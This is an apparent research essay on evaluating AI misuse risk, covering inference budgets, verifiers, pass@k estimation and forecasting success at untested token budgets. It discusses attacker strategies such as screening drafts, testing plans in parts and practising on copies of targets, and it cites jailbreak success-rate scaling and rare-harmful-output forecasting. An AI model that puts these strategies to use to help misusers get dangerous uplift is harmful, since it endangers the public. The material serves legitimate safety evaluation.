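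The length of an operation gives a rough idea of how much a misuser could spend. One group collected login credentials from a software company's customers for about 34 hours, according to *Anthropic's Misuse Report, Condensed to 117 Findings* (Magnus, 2026), an AI-written digest of the report. At 2 million tokens a minute, one account could use at most about 4.1 billion tokens in that time, equivalent to about 80 full-length runs, or $800 at AISI's average price. The rate limit is an assumption and the group may have had more than one account, so this shows only that a serious operation could be cheap.

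The digest also describes the main change as economic, because cheaper attacks made more targets worth attacking. This suggests that some misusers spend a little on each of many targets. An evaluator who assumed that every misuser would spend $1 million on one task would miss this kind of misuse.

Threat reports are much weaker evidence about the largest budgets. A ban cuts an operation short, so the amount spent by then is only a lower bound on what the misuser was willing to spend. Developers also see only what happens on their own services, so their records won't include groups that run open or stolen weights on private hardware. And apart from one case of illicit distillation (training one model on another's outputs), none of the cases in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, so the report provides little evidence about spending on Anthropic's most capable systems.

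Researchers' costs can stand in for missing data on misusers' spending, but they vary widely. Wei and colleagues imagined an adversary with less than $36 of computing, while Ament and colleagues describe research that cost more than $100,000 for one browser. These figures show what someone could do with the money, but not how many misusers would spend it.

Developers could provide much better evidence, since they can see how many tokens each banned account used and when. For each type of misuse, they could publish broad ranges for the tokens used and the time between the first harmful request and the ban. Exact detection times might help misusers plan, but ranges across hundreds of accounts would reveal less. Evaluators could then base the provider's limit on observed cases instead of assuming a week.

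## Whether a misuser can tell which outputs work

A misuser with a large inference budget can ask a model for hundreds of drafts of the same plan or program, but this helps only if they can find one that works. Suppose 2% of a model's drafts are right. If the drafts are independent of one another, the chance that 100 of them include at least one right one is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

If each draft has a 2% chance of being right, a misuser who generates 100 drafts but can't tell which are right, and so picks one at random, still has only a 2% chance of picking a right one. The other 99 drafts don't improve that chance.

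A verifier is any means of telling whether an output works, such as running code or doing a laboratory test. Evaluators who report pass@k can check outputs against an answer key, but a misuser has to find another way to check them.

### Wrong drafts that pass

Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose about 2% of drafts are right, and the misuser's verifier passes all of those and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, about 2 right ones and 10 wrong ones pass, so only 17% of the passed drafts are right. Generating 1,000 drafts doesn't change that share, because about 20 right ones and 98 wrong ones pass.

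Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are right and $f$ the share of wrong drafts that pass. If the verifier passes every right draft, and the misuser picks at random among the drafts that pass, the chance of ending up with a right one after $N$ drafts is

$$S_N = \frac{p}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right], \qquad s = p + (1-p)f.$$

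Here $s$ is the chance that a draft passes. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one draft passes, and $p/s$ is the share of passed drafts that are right. With more drafts, the bracketed term approaches 1 but $p/s$ stays the same, so the whole expression cannot exceed $p/s$.

| Wrong drafts that pass | Success with 10 drafts | Success with 100 drafts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 87% | 100% |
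| 0.1% | 18% | 84% | 95% |
| 1% | 18% | 64% | 67% |
| 10% | 12% | 17% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Pass@k would be 18% for 10 drafts and 87% for 100 in every row of the table. A verifier that passes 1% of wrong drafts barely lowers the misuser's chance of success with 10 drafts, but lowers it by 23 percentage points with 100. Evaluators who raise the number of attempts without accounting for verification will therefore increasingly overstate the danger.

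A verifier that rejects correct drafts is usually a smaller problem than one that accepts wrong drafts, since a misuser whose verifier never accepts a wrong draft can keep generating drafts until one passes. Rejecting correct drafts matters when there is only one draft. In Iyengar's data on a software-engineering agent, filtering a single attempt through a model that judges patches lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct patches.

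The ceiling also rises as the model improves. With the verifier that passes 10% of wrong drafts, the ceiling is 17% if 2% of drafts are right, 71% if 20% are, and 99% if 90% are. At 90%, the misuser hardly needs a verifier. Poor verification therefore protects people only while the model usually fails, and a developer shouldn't expect it to limit misuse of the next model as much as it does for this one.

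### Evidence from programming tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks. Models wrote many solutions to each task, and the benchmarks' ordinary tests served as the verifier. A much larger set of hidden tests then showed which passing solutions were correct. Some of the wrong ones, for example, couldn't handle an empty list, an input the ordinary tests never tried.

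Passing solutions from weaker models were less likely to be correct. For some of these models, the share of passing solutions that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so they couldn't have matched one GPT-4o attempt with any number of retries.

Iyengar's results on one of the same benchmarks seem to contradict this, but they measure how often wrong answers pass the tests, not how often passing answers are wrong, which matters more to a misuser. About 1.5% of wrong answers from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass. If each gives 100 answers, about 2 of the weak model's 12 passing answers are wrong, compared with 3 of the strong model's 93. The strong model's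 passing answers are more trustworthy because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each mistake is more likely to pass.

Acting on a wrong answer can also do harm. Stroebl and colleagues found that if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they examined, even with free computing. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and an answer that passed the check was more likely to be wrong on the hard tasks that remained.

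Acting on a wrong answer could waste months of a misuser's work or lead to their arrest. If 17% of passed drafts are right, acting on one is worthwhile only if the harm to the misuser from failure is less than about a fifth of the benefit from success ($0.17/0.83 \approx 0.2$). Some misusers won't do this calculation or will ignore the result, so the risk of failure is a weak reason for reassurance.

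The models in both studies are old, so the measured ceilings are weak evidence about current models. But the formula applies to any model, so evaluators can use it with new measurements.

### Four properties of a verifier

How much a verifier helps depends on its accuracy, the resources each check requires, the delay before the result, and what happens after a failed check.

The cost of checking matters because a misuser whose drafts are right 2% of the time needs an average of 50 checks to find one that works. At AISI's average of $10 a run, 50 drafts cost $500 in inference. The total is $550 if each check costs $1 and $50,500 if each costs $1,000. In the second case, inference is only about 1% of the total, so cheaper tokens would make almost no difference.

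Delay has a similar effect. Fifty one-minute checks take less than an hour, while fifty three-day checks take 150 days if run one after another, or 15 days if the misuser can run ten at once.

A failed check may also alert defenders. If each failure has a chance $\delta$ of ending the whole operation, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\delta}.$$

This has the same form as the ceiling for an imperfect verifier. With $p$ at 2% and $\delta$ at 10%, the result is again 17%, even though this verifier is perfectly accurate. Failed checks can also use up materials. Someone with enough materials for five tries has about a 10% chance of at least one success, however many drafts the model has written.

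Together these limits determine how many drafts a misuser can actually test:

$$K = \min\left(N,\; \frac{M_c}{c},\; \frac{m\,t}{d},\; R\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of drafts, $M_c$ is the money available for checks, and $c$ is the cost of each check. The misuser has time $t$ for checking and can run $m$ checks at once, each of which takes time $d$. The materials allow $R$ tries. A bigger inference budget mostly raises $N$, which doesn't help if one of the other terms is smaller.

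There are two ways around this that evaluators should take seriously. One is to put a cheap, imperfect check in front of an expensive, accurate one. In the example, a screen that passes 10% of wrong drafts leaves drafts that are right 17% of the time, so the misuser needs about 6 expensive checks on average instead of 50. Extra inference has then replaced most of the laboratory work. (This assumes that the wrong drafts that fool the screen don't also fool the accurate check.)

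The other way is to test a plan in parts. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the model gets each one right 68% of the time, so that only about 2% of complete plans are right. A misuser who can test each step separately needs about 1.5 tries per step, or 15 small tests, instead of nearly 50 tests of the whole plan. A model that almost never produces a complete working plan can still be useful to someone who gets feedback along the way.

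### Resettable and non-resettable targets

In their study of hacking agents, Wei and colleagues distinguish targets by whether an attacker can start again. A resettable target, which they call non-stateful, returns to the same condition before each attempt or exists in several identical copies. A program on the attacker's own computer is an example. A non-resettable, or stateful, target keeps the effects of earlier attempts, like a login page that locks an account after several failures.

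The distinction changes what an agent can do with a small computing budget. With eight hours on an H100 chip, the agent could make up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds each on a resettable target, where a round is one action and its result. It could instead make 5 attempts of 50 rounds, or up to 15 attempts with revised instructions each time.

Part of the gain of more than 40% from revised instructions comes from allowing retries. The starting rate of 58% is the average success rate of a single attempt, while the improved rate counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This comparison is right for an attacker who can reset the target, but it would overstate the improvement for anyone else.

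An attacker gets only one attempt at a non-resettable target, so they have to use their compute to prepare or to make that attempt longer. Longer attempts stopped helping at 40 rounds, which took about 2.5 hours of computing. Another option, training the model on 33 of its own successful runs from a separate set of practice tasks, took about 7 hours, including a final test. The gains were smaller than on resettable targets.

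Training for longer made the model's attempts less varied. The model did better on its first attempt at the practice tasks but worse when it had many attempts. An agent that an attacker has prepared for a single attempt may therefore look weak in a pass@k test, and one prepared for many attempts may look weak in a single-attempt test. Wei and colleagues recommend separate risk assessments for targets that allow only one attempt and targets that allow many.

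The 40% figure comes from a 2024 model. Current models solve much harder hacking tasks, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. The distinction between targets is still relevant because it affects how to interpret a test like The Last Ones, where every attempt starts afresh and no defender reacts to a mistake.

An attacker can sometimes make a non-resettable target partly resettable. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who studies the target, builds a copy that behaves the same way, and practises on it. The copy is an imperfect verifier, because something that works there may fail on the real system. Even so, account lockouts and alarms protect less against a well-funded attacker who can build a copy than against one who must learn on the live target.

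### Software attacks and laboratory work

Wei and colleagues write that cybersecurity tasks inherently have perfect verifiers. This is nearly true of competition tasks, where the agent either finds the hidden text or doesn't. It is less true of real attacks, because an intruder may not know that the system is a decoy or that defenders are already watching. Even so, software attacks usually give much better feedback than biological or chemical work.

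| Property | Software the attacker can copy | Live network | Biological or chemical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Very high | High, apart from decoys and hidden monitoring | Varies; early results may not predict the final one |
| Cost per check | Usually very low | Low | Materials, equipment and skilled labour |
| Delay | Often seconds or minutes | Seconds to hours | Often days or longer |
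| After a failed check | Start again | May lock accounts or alert defenders | Uses up materials and may attract attention |

This comparison is of typical cases, and both sides have exceptions. In computational biology, feedback can be fast, but a program's score is only a prediction of how a design would behave, so some designs will score well and fail in practice. A misuser with a large inference budget could collect many such designs.

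The difference between fields matters for how developers set capability thresholds. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, developers' safety frameworks largely base these thresholds on whether a model would let non-experts reliably produce and deploy a weapon. A model whose drafts are right 2% of the time isn't reliable for non-experts, even if 100 drafts usually include a right one, because non-experts are the least able to pick it out.

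An expert is better placed to tell which outputs work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes misusers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Several of these directly affect how well a misuser can check outputs. Knowledge lets a team reject bad drafts by reading them, infrastructure lets it test the rest, and money and time let it run more tests. If a trained scientist can spot 90% of wrong drafts on sight, that scientist serves as the cheap screen in the earlier example and cuts the laboratory tests needed from 50 to about 6.

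The misusers who can pay for the largest inference budgets often have the best verifiers too. Evaluators can reasonably discount pass@k for a lone novice working on a biological task, but they have much less reason to do so for a well-resourced team.

### Models that check their own work

A misuser without the skill to judge drafts might ask a model to do it. Verification would then be nearly as easy as generation, so the argument's strength depends on how well models can check such outputs.

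*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even the strongest models often can't reliably tell whether their own answers are correct, and that training a model to produce better answers doesn't make it correspondingly better at checking them. Training it to check its answers improves both the checking and the answers. The weakness may therefore come from what developers have chosen to train models to do, and if so, it could shrink quickly.

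Factual knowledge may be a special case. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which uses invented facts to control models' exposure to the data, finds that models are robustly better at verifying facts than generating them, but only within a certain range of exposure. Someone relying on a model to check obscure technical facts can't assume that it recognises a right answer more easily than it produces one.

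Asking several models to check an output helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges had erred independently. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and left the final success rate almost unchanged.

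The same method worked better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by 4.8 points when the judges chose from 64 candidate answers. A different checker, which combines scores from many models, reached 86% to 93% on the mathematics problems but only about 43% on GPQA, worse than a single judge. Good verification in one field is therefore poor evidence of good verification in another, and results from mathematics are not a sound basis for estimating how well a model could check a laboratory protocol.

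Majority voting among the answers has a similar limit. Iyengar reports that for 98% of the problems in another mathematics set, at least one of many samples from an older model had the right answer, but the most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

### Runs with and without correctness feedback

By comparing runs with and without correctness feedback, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a reliable verifier helps a model. The table shows how much resubmission added to success, compared with the first submission alone. (On HealthBench, the feedback was the number of points the answer had earned.)

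| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Significant effect of feedback on eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | Yes |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | No |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | No |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | No |

Feedback made by far the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools and so couldn't run anything to check an answer. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, whereas feedback prompted it to keep looking. Some of the gain may also come from ruling out wrong guesses, although McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to limit this.

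On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the models could already check their answers to some extent by running code. This may be why being told whether an answer was right added less. It doesn't explain the HealthBench result, where the models had no tools and feedback still made no significant difference. Perhaps they couldn't work out what a better answer would contain, even when they knew the current one was lacking. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so a moderate effect there could easily have been missed.

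A bigger token budget also helped more when models received feedback. Going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. An evaluator could therefore get a steep or fairly gentle scaling curve for the same models on the same questions, depending on whether the models receive feedback after each submission.

Even in the condition without feedback, any correct submission counted as a success. A misuser would have to choose among the submissions without an answer key, so the lower scores from counting only the first or last submission are more realistic. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, the scores didn't fall, because models tended to stay with a correct answer once they had found it. In a small pilot, using a model to pick the best submission recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

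All the hacking data in the study came from runs with feedback. Such runs are a good match for attacks on software that can be reset, where the attacker would see the result anyway. The data don't show how much lower the curves would be for an attacker who gets one try at a live network.

### Granting the feedback a misuser would have

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, says dangerous capability evaluations test what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. That depends partly on what the actor can check, so evaluators should decide which actor they are worried about, work out what that person could verify, and give the model the same feedback in the test.

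A misuser who can copy the target software can make many attempts and get immediate, accurate feedback on each. Pass@k is then a fair measure, and a test that allows only one submission will understate the risk. For an attack on a live network, evaluators could let the agent practise on a copy and then score a single attempt on the real target, ending the run if it sets off an alarm.

For a laboratory task, evaluators could give the agent a few checks, perhaps five, and make it wait for the results. They would plot success against both the number of checks and the number of tokens. If success keeps rising with tokens while the checks stay at five, the model is using inference to choose better candidates, and the laboratory work is less of an obstacle than it appears.

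If the misuser couldn't check any outputs, the assessment should score only one final answer from the model. The model should still be allowed to write and compare many drafts, because a misuser could ask it to do the same. Comparing this score with pass@k shows how much of the apparent ability depends on the answer key.

Evaluators can also imitate an imperfect verifier. For example, they could tell the model that an answer passed every time it is right and 10% of the time it is wrong. Using a real checker's errors would be better, because random errors are easier to avoid than wrong answers that every judge accepts.

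Evaluators may guess wrong about what misusers can check. A criminal group could hire a specialist, or someone could publish software that tests designs cheaply. A run with perfect feedback, in which the model learns after every attempt whether it was right, is useful as an upper bound. If the model fails even then, a misuser with a worse verifier is unlikely to do better with the same budget and tools. If it succeeds, evaluators can do a run with more realistic feedback to see how much the success depends on it. The upper bound deserves more attention when the developer plans to publish the weights, because verifiers may improve for years after the release.

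The evaluators' own grader also has to be accurate, because each extra submission is another chance for a wrong answer to be marked right, which inflates the score. McFadyen and colleagues checked theirs on Humanity's Last Exam and found one wrong answer marked right out of 2,186. At that rate, ten submissions would inflate success by at most about half a point, and 100 submissions by about 5 points. Their checked runs averaged about ten submissions, so the effect was small. A grader that was wrong 1% of the time could have added as much as 10 points after ten submissions and 63 after 100.

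## Predicting success at budgets that were not tested

Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of hacking tasks at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, as in AISI's illustration. Evaluators want to know what a misuser could do with 500 million tokens. Three reasonable methods give very different answers:

| Use of the 500 million tokens | Assumption | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 500 million | Success keeps rising in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget | 48% |
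| Ten attempts of 50 million | Every task has a 30% chance on each attempt | 97% |
| Ten attempts of 50 million | The model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 30% |

The straight line rises by 17.9 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The 97% is $1-0.7^{10}$. In the last row, extra attempts do not raise the success rate, because the model solves the same tasks every time.

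All three answers are consistent with the data because both measured figures are averages over tasks. Evaluators who ran each task once can't tell from an average of 30% whether the same tasks would succeed on every run. They also didn't test budgets above 50 million tokens, so they don't know whether the trend continues beyond that.

Repeating each task five times would help show whether 97% or 30% is the better prediction. If the model has a 30% chance on every task, it will fail about 17% of tasks all five times and solve almost none all five times. If it always solves some tasks and never solves the others, it will fail 70% every time and solve 30% every time. But repeats at 50 million tokens don't test the straight line, because the line predicts success on longer runs. Even if the line is right, sampling error with 100 runs, each on a different task, makes the 95% interval around 48%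 roughly 33% to 63%.

### Estimating success over many attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used a standard estimator of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a task with $N$ runs, of which $C$ succeeded, it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs drawn at random from the $N$ are all failures. Evaluators calculate this for each task and average the results. With 3 successes in 10 runs, pass@5 is 92%, but putting the observed 30% into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives only 83%. That shortcut gives an estimate that is too low on average, because underestimating a task's success rate lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

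The estimator works only when $k$ is no larger than $N$. Ten runs per task can't give pass@100, so evaluators who want it have to fit a curve and extend it. Brown and colleagues fitted

$$\log c \approx a k^{b}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c \approx \exp(a k^{b}),$$

where $c$ is the share of tasks solved within $k$ attempts. When $a$ and $b$ are both negative, $c$ climbs towards 100% more and more slowly.

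In one of their experiments, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of software issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. A curve of this form through those two points reaches 70% at 2,500 attempts and 87% at 250,000. A straight line in the logarithm of attempts reaches 73% at 2,500 and 106%, which is impossible, at 250,000. The choice of curve therefore makes little difference at 10 times the largest tested budget but a large difference at 1,000 times.

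Brown and colleagues found that the law fitted most of their tasks and models, though less exactly than the laws that relate a model's performance to its training compute. It fitted poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal mathematical proofs. The Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts each, so there was no useful curve to fit to their results.

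### How hard tasks shape the curve

The power law seems odd at first, because the chance of failing all $k$ attempts at a single task with success rate $p$ is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that individual tasks behave this way and asked why the average across tasks improves much more slowly.

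Their answer is that a test contains some tasks the model almost never solves. Once the model has solved the easy tasks, each remaining one needs many more attempts than the last. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ at large $k$ only if the density of tasks with success rate $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near $p = 0$. When $b$ is smaller, more tasks have success rates near zero, and success improves more slowly with extra attempts.

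A hypothetical test illustrates the mechanism. It has four groups of tasks of equal size, with success rates per attempt of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. In the last column, the success rate for the two hardest groups is zero instead.

| Attempts per task | Solved, if all four groups are possible | Solved, if the two hardest are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 19% | 19% |
| 100 | 43% | 41% |
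| 1,000 | 68% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 50% |

Evaluators who stop at 100 attempts see 43% or 41%, a difference they could easily attribute to noise. At 10,000 attempts, the true figures are 91% and 50%. With 20 tasks in each group, about two tasks from the 0.1% group would have been solved at least once within 100 attempts, and those successes are nearly all the evidence that separates the two cases. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only after two successes. That rule is sensible for comparing models, but it excludes tasks solved only once, which are the evidence a forecaster most needs.

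The power law also no longer holds when no hard tasks remain. Schaeffer and colleagues studied data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Every prompt jailbroke Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very hard prompts, and the attackers' success rate rose faster than any power law would predict.

### Better estimates from few samples

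Because the spread of success rates determines the curve, evaluators can estimate the spread first and calculate the curve from it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on synthetic data with a known exponent. Their relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the averaged curve.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, improve on that method, which they find underestimates success at large $k$. They also explain why the usual method of fitting a line to log-log data predicts poorly. The points aren't independent, since evaluators calculate pass@1, pass@2 and so on from the same runs. They also differ in reliability, and the true curve may not be a power law in the range that a small test covers.

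Their alternative treats the tasks' success rates as draws from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely. The prediction is then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. In the opening example, a fairly narrow spread around 30% ($\alpha=3$, $\beta=7$) gives 91% after ten attempts. A wide spread with the same average ($\alpha=0.3$, $\beta=0.7$) gives 62%.

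Kazdan and colleagues also changed how runs are divided among tasks. Their procedure always samples the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. The first success on a hard task helps much more in predicting success over 1,000 attempts than learning whether an easy task succeeds 25% or 75% of the time, because the easy task is almost certain to succeed at least once either way. The procedure's own benefit was clear on synthetic data but hard to isolate on real data.

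They tested the whole method on mathematics problems, programming contests and jailbreaking prompts with 10,000 recorded attempts each. They used small samples to predict success over 10 to 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were the most accurate across models and datasets, while the log-log line often predicted success rates above 100%.

The method has two weaknesses for hazard assessment. A beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, so the forecast climbs towards 100% as attempts increase, even if half the tasks are impossible. The method also assumes that each attempt starts afresh, but a misuser can learn from failure. Formulas for independent attempts will understate what such a misuser can do. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws, giving agents the lessons of a failed attempt before they started again raised success by 5 to 7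 percentage points on tasks they had failed the first time.

### Forecasting from the extreme tail

Someone misusing a model can also vary the request. Among 100,000 phrasings of a dangerous question, one may work far better than any the evaluators tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of phrasings to forecast how well the most effective phrasing in a much larger set will work.

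They start from the probability that a given query produces the harmful output, which can be above zero even if every answer the evaluators saw was a refusal. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the sample. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme tail of such scores follows

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten scores and extend the line to larger $n$.

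For example, suppose the best query in 100 works with probability $10^{-4}$ and the best in 1,000 with probability $10^{-3}$. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On the fitted line, it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.25 and then about 1.69. The forecast success probability for the best query in 100,000 is therefore about 2%, though the best query in the sample of 1,000 worked only about 0.1% of the time.

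Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample.

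This accuracy is useful for a warning, but not for deciding whether a risk is 1% or 10%. The forecasts also depend on future queries resembling the tested ones, and a determined misuser will adapt. Cost makes forecasting harder still for agents. Jones and colleagues could read the probability of a short answer directly from the model, but nobody can do that for a 50-million-token attack. When they estimated probabilities by repeated sampling, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. A million hacking runs at AISI's average of $10 would cost $10 million.

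### What zero successes allow

Evaluators often see no successes at all on the most dangerous tasks. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the $3/n$ rule for the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is good for large $n$ but poor for small $n$. After five failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 45%, whereas $3/n$ gives 60%.

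A small success rate per attempt can still produce a large risk over many attempts. If the success rate is at the upper bound, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-0.05^{K/n}$. The table applies this formula to a misuser who makes 1,000 attempts.

| Failures in the test | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
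| 100 | 3% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

At $10 a run, the misuser's 1,000 attempts cost $10,000. To lower the bound on the misuser's chance of success to 5%, evaluators would need 58,400 failures, which would cost $584,000. That is 58 times what the misuser spends, and the ratio is the same for every task. For hazards where retries are cheap and safe, repeated failures will almost never be enough to rule out success, and evaluators need some other reason to believe the model can't do the task.

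These are upper bounds, not forecasts, because a model with no chance of success would also fail all ten attempts. Evaluators should be careful about pooling results across tasks. If a model fails all five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the 355 failures give an upper bound of about 0.8% on its average success rate, but the five failures on any one task allow a success rate there of up to 45%.

The bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. After a thousand failed attempts, each capped at 1 million tokens, evaluators could correctly report an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate, but the model might still solve the task every time with 10 million tokens.

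### Why longer attempts are harder to predict

Evaluators can use probability theory to forecast success over more attempts, provided that the attempts are independent. They have no such rule for longer attempts, because each step depends on the ones before. An agent may find the password it needs at 60 million tokens, or it may go wrong at 5 million and never recover. Evaluators therefore choose a curve for forecasting longer attempts mainly because it fitted earlier data.

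METR describes two common patterns, the straight line in the logarithm of spending and constant percentage returns, in which a given percentage increase in spending always brings the same percentage increase in score. A third option is the log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at a ceiling $S_{\max}$:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the budget, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the budget at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and $\beta$ sets the steepness. All the curves below pass through 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million.

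| Curve | Forecast at 500 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 35% | 35% |
| Straight line in the logarithm of tokens | 48% |
| Log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% | 66% |
| Constant percentage returns | 108%, which is impossible |

More points below 50 million would rule out some of these curves. But the ceiling has little effect on the early part of an S-curve, so evaluators can't estimate the ceiling well until the curve starts to flatten.

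The best evidence for the log-sigmoid comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed team of five models on 134 long tasks. The team fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours of 12-hour runs and predicted the rest to within one point on a 100-point scale. The curve also fitted runs of up to 72 hours, and over all the data its typical error was 0.39 points, against 0.72 for a straight line. (The straight line has one parameter fewer, so it had less freedom to fit.)

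Those results are impressive, but they don't justify a tenfold extrapolation from 50 million tokens to 500 million, since going from 6.5 hours to 12 is less than a doubling. The accuracy was also measured on the average over 134 tasks, whereas a hazard assessment may depend on three or four. Single tasks showed long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, and the fit got steadily worse as the team averaged over fewer tasks.

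### Forecasting from cheaper runs

In July 2026 AISI listed how to estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question. It said it was developing methods and preparing a paper that breaks scaling curves into their parts. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, appears to be that paper. At least two of them, Ole Jorgensen and Cozmin Ududec, work at AISI.

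They argue that evaluators should model individual tasks instead of the smooth average across them. The number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale, so success is rare below a certain budget and rises quickly around it. Restarting at random, with a constant small chance of success per attempt, would produce a much wider spread, in which the middle 80% of successes cover a 22-fold range of total tokens. They therefore treat longer attempts and more attempts as separate kinds of scaling.

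If each task has its own narrow range, the 48% forecast in the opening example amounts to a claim that about 18% of the tasks need between 50 million and 500 million tokens. Evaluators can check whether the test contains such tasks. By AISI's fitted relation between tokens and human time, tasks that need ten times the tokens take a person 10 to 27 times as long. If the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and the model already solves tasks of that length with 50 million tokens, there is probably little left for the line to climb. (AISI's newest models did score higher still with 100 million tokens or more, so the rise hadn't ended at 50 million.)

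Jorgensen and colleagues fitted their model to 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens and could tell successive generations of AI models apart. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens in total, while the full evaluation, with five runs at each of 107 tasks and a cap of 50 million tokens per run, can use nearly 27 billion. But telling which of two AI models is better is easier than predicting how well either will do at 50 million tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that the tasks a new model solves for the first time are hard to predict from older models, and those tasks matter most for a capability threshold. They conclude that evaluators will still have to run tests with large token budgets as well.

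Another approach makes better use of runs that hit the cap. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats such a run as a partial observation, which shows only that success would take more tokens than the cap. It calculates upper bounds on the tokens an agent will need for a new task, using methods from survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Forecasts for budgets larger than the longest run still need an assumed curve.

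### Combining length and number

A misuser with 500 million tokens is free to choose how to divide them. If $S_k(x)$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts of $x$ tokens each succeeds, the figure to forecast for a total budget $B$ is

$$\max_k \; S_k\!\left(\frac{B}{k}\right),$$

assuming the misuser can recognise the attempt that worked.

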